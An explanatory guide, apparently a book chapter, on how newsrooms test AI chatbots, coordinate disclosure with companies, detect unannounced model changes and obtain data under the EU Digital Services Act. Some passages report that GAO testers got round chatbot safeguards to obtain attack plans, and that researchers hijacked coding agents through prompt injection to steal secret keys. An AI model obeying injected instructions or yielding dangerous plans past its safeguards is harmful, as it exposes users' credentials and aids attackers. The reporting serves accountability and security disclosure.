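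3. Keep the other prompts back and promise to publish them with the story. Run them from a different account, because a company that looks up one conversation can find the rest of that account's history. The company may fairly complain that it has to answer for results it hasn't fully seen.
4. Ask questions that need a date or a number as an answer. The company may refuse, but the story can report the refusal.
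5. Retest when the reply arrives or the deadline passes, using the questions and controls from the first round as well as the ones kept back. This may delay the story by a day or two.
6. Publish both results with their dates, along with the company's reply. If the fault has gone, the headline has to be in the past tense, and fewer people may read it.

Reuters followed much of this order when it tested Grok both before and after asking xAI for comment. For the invented Tarn Chat case, the questions to the company might be:

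- Which model snapshot, system prompt and filters did free users of the website get at 14:07 UTC on 18 November?
- Have you changed any of these since, when, and was it because of our findings?
- When did you first learn that the chatbot recommended honey for babies under one?
- What failure rate did you measure before and after any fix, and over how many tries?
- How many people got this advice, and will you tell them?
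- Will you keep the old version and the logs?

Delaying a story can harm people. If 1,000 parents a day ask Tarn Chat about honey and it fails 30% of the time, each day of delay means about 300 more dangerous answers. The newsroom should warn Tarn AI as soon as it has sealed the first round, even if the article is weeks away. It may lose the story, because the company could fix the fault and announce the fix itself. But getting the fault fixed matters more than the scoop, and the sealed record would still show what the chatbot did before.

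The deadline also depends on the harm. One working day is enough for a company to block a dangerous answer and give a first response. Finding the cause takes longer, but the newsroom can add the company's explanation to the story after publication. For a fault that puts nobody in danger, several days would be fairer, though the product is then more likely to change before publication.

### A government test without notice

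In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without warning the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how two of the chatbots produced feasible plans for a bombing and two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every case, for instance by refusing or by suspending accounts, but GAO got round them. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and noted that the information in them wasn't new.

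The companies could not prepare for these tests, but they got a chance to respond. Their officials generally said they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Outsiders cannot check such a reply, because it mentions no specific change or date.

GAO's results have limits too. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written comparison of the press coverage, pointed out that GAO tested each chatbot only once. A single test can't give a failure rate. GAO also labelled the chatbots A to D instead of naming them. This avoids telling would-be attackers which one to use for what, but it means outsiders can't ask a company whether it has fixed the fault behind a particular plan.

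### How software security keeps a record

Security researchers have long faced the same conflict, and they deal with it through *coordinated disclosure*. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days. The maker normally publishes an *advisory*, a notice of what was wrong and which versions were affected. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Programs use the catalogue to check a company's computers for known flaws, and anyone can look up a flaw years after it was fixed.

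Software makers can keep such records even when they have a great many flaws to track. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed roughly 972 vulnerabilities, 112 of them critical, according to a report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*).

AI companies don't always do this, even for security flaws. The security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins researchers, found that outsiders could hijack AI agents that do programming work, such as reviewing code, and steal secret access keys. The agents came from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them: $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and $1,337 from Google, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

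In 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 for severity (critical), but its only public notice was an update to the security advice in its documentation. GitHub had at first dismissed the report as a known issue that it "could not reproduce". Customers who stayed on an old version might never learn that they were exposed.

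The companies have a case, because there may be no complete fix to announce. GitHub classed the problem as a known limitation of the design, and The Next Web acknowledged that such flaws come more from the model's behaviour than from mistakes in the code. Google, for example, added instructions to the system prompt, but Guan said this left the underlying risk in place. Companies also have far more reports to handle now that AI finds bugs quickly. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record of more than $20 million in a year, while Apple capped the number of bugs each researcher could file.

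Customers need the warning even more when a flaw has no complete fix, because they can limit what they let the agent do. This kind of flaw can also get a CVE number. In August 2026, researchers from the security firm Novee disclosed further flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches for its flaw and assigned it a CVE number.

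A public change log is a kind of record that takes less effort to keep. The firm Backslash Security read the logs for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found more than 30 security fixes between April and early June 2026 that Anthropic had not otherwise publicised. Backslash could trace each fix to a version and a date, and credited Anthropic with documenting "more than anyone", according to CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem*. People who use a chatbot on a website seldom get a log like this.

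Wrong or harmful AI answers have no equivalent of CVE, the public list of software security flaws. The coordination centre that Longpre and others proposed in 2025 would also keep a public list of known AI flaws and how developers responded, which would partly fill the gap, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). At the time, the team was still discussing a pilot with possible partners. Until such a list exists, the published story is often the only public record of a failure.

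Journalists should not copy the 90-day wait, though. The wait gives the maker time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it, but a story about bad advice on honey warns parents without helping attackers. For a jailbreak, a newsroom can publish the result without revealing the wording.

### Answering the standard replies

Companies answer critical tests in a few familiar ways, and each reply is sometimes right.

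| Reply | When it is fair | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| "That was an older version" | The product changed after the test | The version label and date from the test, and a retest of the current product |
| "Those prompts are unrealistic" | The testers tried to provoke the failure, but the story implies that ordinary users meet it | Questions from real users, with separate results for adversarial prompts |
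| "We could not reproduce it" | The answer depended on the tester's memory, settings or account | A witness who opened the share link, and a failure rate from many tries on a new account |
| "That is expected behaviour" | The company had clearly warned users | Copies of its help pages and advertising from the day of the test |

A company that says it couldn't reproduce a failure should say how many times it tried. At Tarn Chat's failure rate of 30%, five attempts would all miss the fault 17% of the time. If the testers send their request IDs, the company can look up the original answers instead.

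Whether prompts are unrealistic depends on what the test is for. GAO was testing safeguards against people who mean harm, so it had to behave like them. A test of the answers parents get about baby food should use the questions parents ask.

ThreatCluster complains that companies call AI security flaws "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". A company that says this is conceding that the product works as reported, which leaves open whether it told its customers.

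### When the findings are out of date

Companies often have good reason to say that critics tested an older version, because careful studies are slow. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about the news. For the EBU's report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", rather than choosing them to cause mistakes. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy, at 20%.

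The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and the EBU published the study on 21 October, 19 weeks after the last answer. By then, free users of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so OpenAI could fairly say that the study had not tested its current product. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, but Google had less reason to object because Gemini was still running on a model with the same name, 2.5 Flash, in mid-October.

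Google could have objected to the prompts instead. The testers began each question by asking the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Few ordinary users would do that, and most of Gemini's problems were with sources.

The companies' replies can also be out of date. The German broadcaster DW included an OpenAI statement in its report on the October study, but OpenAI had given that statement to the BBC in February, before the broadcasters had collected any of the answers, so it couldn't address the study's results.

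The BBC had run a smaller study on answers from December 2024, so it could check whether its own results had changed. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large (*z* ≈ 3.4, if the answers were independent). But the second set of questions may have been easier, because it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots. However, the second study used free versions of the chatbots, which may be weaker than the mostly paid versions used in the first. The chatbots probably improved, but it is uncertain by how much.

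In July 2026, 13 months after the broadcasters had collected the answers, the 45% figure still appeared in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). EBU (2025) had said it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but apparently no newer figure had replaced the 45%.

A later test had a more favourable result. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, reported on putting 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than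 search engines*). The 2025 and 2026 tests measured different things, so the newer result doesn't show that the 45% has fallen. But anyone who quotes the 2025 figure to describe today's chatbots should know about it.

Academic research can take even longer to appear. The experiment on Facebook's feed took place around the 2020 election, and *Science* published it in 2023. Peer review causes some of this delay, but it also catches mistakes. GAO ran its tests in the spring of 2026, and the public first saw its report, dated 16 October, on 18 November, at least five months after the tests.

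An old finding is still true of the period it covers. In late May 2025, people who asked who the Pope was could still be told it was Francis, who had died in April. A newer model is not always better, as Ford and colleagues found with GPT and Claude. A company that says its current version has improved can publish failure rates for both versions. EBU asked developers to publish their results regularly for each language and market.

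### Testing on a schedule

Outsiders can answer much of the complaint that their findings are out of date by repeating a smaller test at fixed intervals and dating every result. In NewsGuard's regular tests, cited by EBU, chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of false answers nearly doubled. A single test in 2025 would have found the false answers but missed the drop in refusals, which probably helped to cause them.

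Smaller tests are less precise. If 45 answers out of 100 have a significant problem, the 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%, compared with 43% to 47% for the broadcasters' 2,709 answers. A monthly test of 100 answers would detect a fall in that share from 76% to 40% but would probably miss one from 45% to 40%. It would need far less work than the broadcasters' study, in which 271 journalists rated the answers.

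A large study can use the same idea just before publication. If the broadcasters had asked the current chatbots a random 200 of their questions in early October, they could have printed the new results beside the old ones. Instead, they listed the newer versions and acknowledged that the updates might have improved the answers. If there is no time for even a short retest, the headline figure should include the date, as in "45% of answers in May and June 2025".

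## Detecting changes that a company has not announced

A newsroom that repeats a test on a schedule will sometimes get different answers even though the company has announced no change. The first widely read study of this problem, from July 2023, also showed how easily people can misread such changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to GPT-4's March and June snapshots. GPT-4's accuracy in saying whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June snapshot no longer followed the instruction to think step by step.

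The first version of the study had reported a much larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, which led to headlines about ChatGPT getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers in that version were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers instead. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, and the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither snapshot could test for primes and that only the default guess had changed. They said readers had confused a model's capability (what it can do) with its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). Companies keep adjusting behaviour through extra training, while capabilities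 stay largely the same.

The 84% and 51% come from a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites. The June snapshot still answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The March snapshot got 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right, probably by spotting the easy composites and guessing "prime" for the rest. Many of the composites were easy because the researchers drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. So the critics had a point about capability, but people who used the same prompt in June did get worse answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that users may feel little difference between the two problems.

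OpenAI had labelled both snapshots with their dates, so the study measured the effects of a known update rather than uncovering a hidden one. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse but said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". To find a hidden change, testers have to query the same product name repeatedly and know how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

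### Tracking a model's probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer. They give them as *log probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned these numbers into a cheap test for changes:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and save the log probabilities that come with it, usually for 5 to 20 tokens.
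2. Repeat the request, because the numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model.
3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier requests and again over the later ones. The test statistic *S* is the average gap between the two:

   *S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

   where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *m* is the number of tokens.
4. Shuffle all the requests into two random groups, calculate *S* again, and do this many times. If hardly any shuffle gives an *S* as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

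The researchers tried this on five small models and 290 altered copies of them. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their test scored 0.92 with ten requests before a change and ten after, and it could detect a single step of extra training. A conventional test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.88. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the new test every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

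Frequent testing produces many false alarms. A tester who checks every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year. At the usual false-alarm rate of one in 20, a model that never changed would set off about 438 alarms. The researchers therefore used a much stricter rule in their study of real services. They compared each set of 24 hourly results with the 24 before it, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule would miss many of the small changes the test could detect in the laboratory.

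Researchers monitored 189 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, and xAI's 14 had one, in Grok 4. Thirty-four of the 37 were in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can alter the copy it runs or the software around it, so the model a customer uses can change even though the published weights don't, which the customer might not expect.

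The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside these companies can say how many of the 37 alarms were false.

The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there. OpenAI may have done this for reasons unrelated to the checks, and its own API still allowed them.

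### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a newer method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same score. Under the usual sampling formula, tied scores give a 50–50 split at any temperature. If an update raises one score by just 0.05, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 51–49, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it becomes 99–1, and a few requests are enough. Prompts for which one token scores clearly higher than the rest are useless at low temperatures, because a small change leaves the first token the same.

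The method has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these prompts and send each 50 times, to record the normal mix of answers.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the new mix with the old one.

The comparison uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the changes in each answer's share. If the answers to a prompt go from a 50–50 split to all being the same, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will still give three identical answers to three requests a quarter of the time, so one prompt isn't enough. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. The researchers also required the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four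 days and then above it for at least as long. This rule screens out most false alarms, but it also misses any change that the company reverses within four days.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier group, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a company that hosts models. On 29 January 2026, the company had started redirecting requests for an older Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters. This match is good evidence that the method can detect a real swap. Two other changes might reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model, and the other five remain unexplained.

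Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. But the researchers left out expensive models, so their results show little about how often companies change their most advanced models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the testers could not see the first token.

Both methods compare a model with its own past, so they cannot help someone who starts after the change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two sellers of the same model. The test repeatedly asks for a letter, number or colour from a short list, because models differ in which answers they give most often. It then compares a reseller's mix of answers with that of a trusted source, such as the developer's own API. An audit of 250 requests costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and usually detects when a reseller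 has substituted another model. With some models, however, the test also flagged a small change in the settings.

### What an alarm cannot show

An alarm from any of these tests means that something in the system has probably changed. It doesn't show whether the company altered the weights, the system prompt or the hardware, why it did so, or whether the answers got better or worse. In one of the 37 cases from 2025, the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider's software converted text to tokens. An alarm is most useful as a signal to rerun saved questions that day, while people at the company still remember what they did.

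If these tests raise no alarm, that is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If a company adds a filter for questions about honey and babies, the model's reply to "x" will stay the same. The tests could therefore miss many of the unannounced fixes that matter most to reporters. They also can't monitor most consumer apps, which don't show probabilities or let users set the temperature.

Web search alone can make an unchanged app look as if the company has fixed it. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the raid, and ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. Two days later the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question and got the right answer, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Anyone comparing the two answers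 might have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the fault in between.

The Tow Center noticed that ChatGPT had searched the web the second time. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the group attributed the difference to ChatGPT being inconsistent about when it searches. This is probably right, but OpenAI could have adjusted the search rules in between, and one answer from each date can't rule that out. Asking 50 times on each day would have shown how often ChatGPT searched and whether that share had changed. Testers should note whether each answer cites web pages, and report answers with and without a search separately.

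### Comparing published prompts and policies

When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can see some changes directly. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, had an AI coding tool split Anthropic's page of published prompts into a separate file for each model. The tool then loaded the files into Git, a program for tracking changes that can list every line that differs between two versions.

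The comparison showed that from 16 April 2026, Claude had a new instruction not to give specific diet or exercise numbers to people who show signs of disordered eating. A newsroom that had tested Claude on this subject would have a date and a likely cause for any improvement. But Anthropic released a new model on the same day, so a before-and-after test could not separate the effects of the two changes.

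Another new line allowed Claude to decline to give one-word answers on contested issues. This could distort a retest that uses yes-or-no questions, because Claude might refuse that format more often even if its position had not changed.

A deleted line is harder to interpret. Anthropic removed the statement that Donald Trump is the current president, which Willison attributes to the new model having learned this in training. Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, followed the prompts as far as Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and found that Anthropic had also moved some of the work from the prompt into Claude's tools. Since the company doesn't publish its descriptions of those tools, an instruction removed from the public prompt may still be in force. Willison got a list of the tools only by asking Claude, whose answer is weak evidence.

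Testers can compare policy and help pages in the same way, using archived copies. If a Tarn AI page called the chatbot "suitable for family health questions" in a copy from 3 November, and a copy from 19 November lacks those words, the company must have removed them in between. Saving the page daily would narrow the removal date to about a day. It's best to extract the plain text before comparing copies, because menus and page designs change often and fill the comparison with irrelevant differences.

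If a company deletes a promise from its policy, that is a good reason to retest the product and ask the company about the deletion. The new policy doesn't prove that the product has changed, because the company may only have revised the wording on new legal advice. If the product did change, it may have changed weeks before the policy did.

### Testing the app itself every day

Since API monitors can't detect most changes to apps, some outsiders repeatedly give an app the same tasks. A tracker called Marginlab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the pass rate has to move for the change to count as more than chance. The threshold is about 13.8 percentage points over one day, 4.8 over a week and 2.3 over four weeks. The tracker's maker said on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the daily results were "not super useful"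 and that the tests would cost $100–150 a day at API prices. The project used a $200-a-month subscription instead.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats such monitoring as *change-point detection*, in which testers have to balance false alarms against delay. A classic method keeps a running total of shortfalls:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *baseline* − *score*ₜ − *allowance*)

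The allowance mostly cancels small day-to-day dips, while a lasting decline adds up in the running total. Suppose a coding tool normally passes 60% of 50 daily tasks, the allowance is four points, and an update lowers the true pass rate by eight points. A single day's result would cross the 13.8-point threshold only about one day in five. With the running total, an alarm set at 20 points would go off after five or six days on average, but there would also be a false alarm about every five months. Setting it at 30 points would cut false alarms to about one every two years but increase the delay to eight days.

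In January 2026 a Hacker News discussion of this kind of tracker led Anthropic to confirm a fault. An engineer from the Claude Code team wrote that the company had introduced a problem on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, also joined the discussion and warned that random variation could explain much of the movement in the tracker's scores. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The tracker's figures were too imprecise to show how much damage the fault had done.

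### When users notice first

Users often notice changes before monitoring detects them, because they use the product for far more tasks than a tester can cover. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults in its infrastructure (InfoQ, 2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. It denied ever reducing quality because of demand, which many users had suspected it of doing.

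A second wave of complaints began in March 2026. On 16 April Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged lowering Claude Code's default level of reasoning but denied doing it to save computing power. A week later the company published a fuller explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium instead of high reasoning effort by default, to shorten long waits. Anthropic had announced this in a message inside the product.
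- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that users had left idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. In a later test, this lowered performance by 3%.

The API was unaffected, so even a perfect API monitor would have missed all three problems. A tracker that ran Claude Code on 50 tasks a day could have completed only about 200 tasks while the length limit was in force, enough to detect a drop of about seven points but not a three-point drop. Anthropic also missed the problems. Its staff often used versions of the product that differed from the public's, and its pre-release tests were too narrow, according to InfoQ (2026).

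Complaints are much weaker evidence of the cause. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that Claude was researching code less often before editing it. This was far better evidence than a general impression, and InfoQ judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's account. But she attributed the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the update changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned.

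Anthropic's three changes don't fully explain her results either, because she dated the start of the decline to February and the first change came on 4 March. Her work might have become harder, or there might have been another fault. Some users quoted by Fortune (2026) did not trust the company to have found everything. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had helped it find and fix the problems. But the February update had made the cause harder for outsiders to investigate, because it hid Claude's reasoning, which was the most direct evidence of whether Claude was thinking less.

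## Getting company data under the EU Digital Services Act

The company holds the logs, test results and dated lists of changes that could settle a dispute about an unannounced change. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on social networks, marketplaces, search engines and similar services, gives some researchers a legal right to ask for them. Before the DSA, independent researchers either worked in a legal grey zone, at risk of retaliation, or depended on close collaboration with the companies, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

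The right covers only services in the Act's top tier. These average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had that designation before, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT was the first chatbot in the tier, so the Act would not have helped the Claude users who wanted to know why their answers had got worse.

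ChatGPT's designation is based on OpenAI's own figure of about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). PYMNTS reported that OpenAI confirmed its published figures include only people who used ChatGPT for search.

OpenAI's new duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. If it notified OpenAI on 31 August, as Search Engine Journal reports, the four months end on 31 December 2026. PPC Land describes this deadline as the end of December, while law firms such as Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), describe it as January 2027. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which allows only three months and is probably a mistake. Researchers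 can already ask for data about AI features in services that the Commission designated earlier, such as AI Overviews in Google Search and Grok on X.

### Which conversations count as search

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a prompt. It is unclear whether the top-tier duties also cover chats in which ChatGPT doesn't search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that most conversations may not be covered. The duties should cover a request for the names of the candidates in a local election, but they might not cover a discussion of whom to vote for.

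Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the law more broadly. They point out that the Act makes OpenAI assess risks from its service and any "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, a precedent OpenAI could use to argue for the narrow reading.

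On the narrow reading, the company in the invented Tarn Chat example could refuse to share anything about the answer that recommended honey for a baby, because the chatbot cited no web pages. That reading would be awkward to apply, though, because the product often determines automatically whether to search. The Tow Center found that ChatGPT was inconsistent about searching when asked about Maduro's capture, so the same question could fall under the Act one day and outside it another. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, researchers would do well to ask for data on answers with and without a search as separate items, so that a dispute over one doesn't hold up the other.

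### Publicly available data, and the fine on X

Article 40 of the Act offers two routes to data. Under paragraph 12, companies must give researchers, without undue delay, data that is already publicly accessible on the service, in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need a university post. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), people at non-profit organisations can qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. Researchers may use the data only to study *systemic risks*, the Act's term for large-scale harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health or children.

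This route works best for social networks, where most posts are public. ChatGPT shows each answer to one person, so hardly anything on it is public except pages such as shared conversations. AI Overviews are a better target, because Google shows them to anyone who searches. A non-profit could ask Google for a way to collect the summaries for 500 health questions every day, which would give it a dated record of which summaries disappeared after a critical news story. Google might object that the summaries vary from user to user.

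On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The other two breaches were a poor advertising archive and misleading blue check marks. X's terms of service had barred even eligible researchers from *scraping*, or automatically copying, its public pages. So in the Commission's view, a company cannot use its terms to take away researchers' right of access.

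The Commission published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024 but did not approve the company's compliance plan until two years later, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. The fine also did not concern internal data. Researchers had been able to request that data for only five weeks when the Commission announced the fine.

### Internal data for vetted researchers

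Paragraph 4 of Article 40 covers data that the public can't see. Only *vetted researchers*, whom a national regulator has approved for one specific project, can get this data. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (the delegated act), which took effect on 29 October 2025.

Every applicant must be affiliated with a university or another organisation whose main purpose is research, conducted not for private profit. The organisation can be outside the EU. Applicants must also declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose its funding, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application must describe the data and explain why the project needs it, for how long, and how the researchers will protect it. If they want personal data, they need a legal basis under the EU's privacy law (GDPR). If the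 data is available elsewhere, they must justify asking for it, for instance by showing that the other source is unreliable.

It is difficult for researchers to describe data they have never seen. The delegated act makes companies publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. Researchers can ask for data that isn't listed if they can guess that it exists.

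The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the research organisation's own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The second regulator always makes the decision. For ChatGPT that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which expects a high volume of applications and encourages researchers in other EU countries to go through their own regulator, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
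2. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a "reasoned request" or tells the researcher why it won't. The request sets the date by which the company must give access, and the conditions. The regulator can take longer if it explains the delay and names a new date.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
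4. A company that disagrees with the decision has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator can decline. If the regulator agrees, they have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the mediation can last another 40. The company pays for it. If it fails, the regulator's decision stands, though the company can still go to court.

Van de Kerkhof (2025) calculates in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that this can take up to 150 working days in total, which is longer than some researchers' funding lasts. His total leaves out the 25 working days for requesting and arranging the mediation.

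### Where journalists stand

Neither route mentions journalists, so their position depends on who employs them. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom has a reasonable claim to public data under paragraph 12, if the project is designed to study a systemic risk and not just to find a story. A commercial newspaper's claim is much weaker, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests. If the subject is AI Overviews, which publishers blame for lost readers, the newspaper has a direct financial stake in the result.

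Either kind of newsroom normally needs a partner to get internal data. In the simplest arrangement, the newsroom brings the documented failure, the prompts and the test results, and a university team applies for the data and analyses it. The delegated act requires proof of affiliation for every applicant, so the university can't simply pass the raw data to a reporter who isn't named in the application. It can share its findings, which it has to publish.

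A reporter with a visiting fellowship might also qualify in their own right, because regulators can accept an employment contract or "any other form of legal association" as proof of affiliation. The reporter would still have to declare independence from commercial interests, which could be hard if their employer hopes to sell the story. This route is too uncertain to rely on until a regulator has approved such a case.

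Newsrooms also give up some secrecy. When a regulator sends a request to a company, it publishes a summary that includes the research topic, the company's name and the data requested. A competitor can read it months before the partners have any results. But reporters outside a project can also use these summaries to find out what researchers are asking for and which conditions the regulator set.

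### The first requests

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research and campaign group, applied to the German regulator in the first week for data on Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google. It suspects that the summaries are taking readers away from news sites and so threatening the variety of the media.

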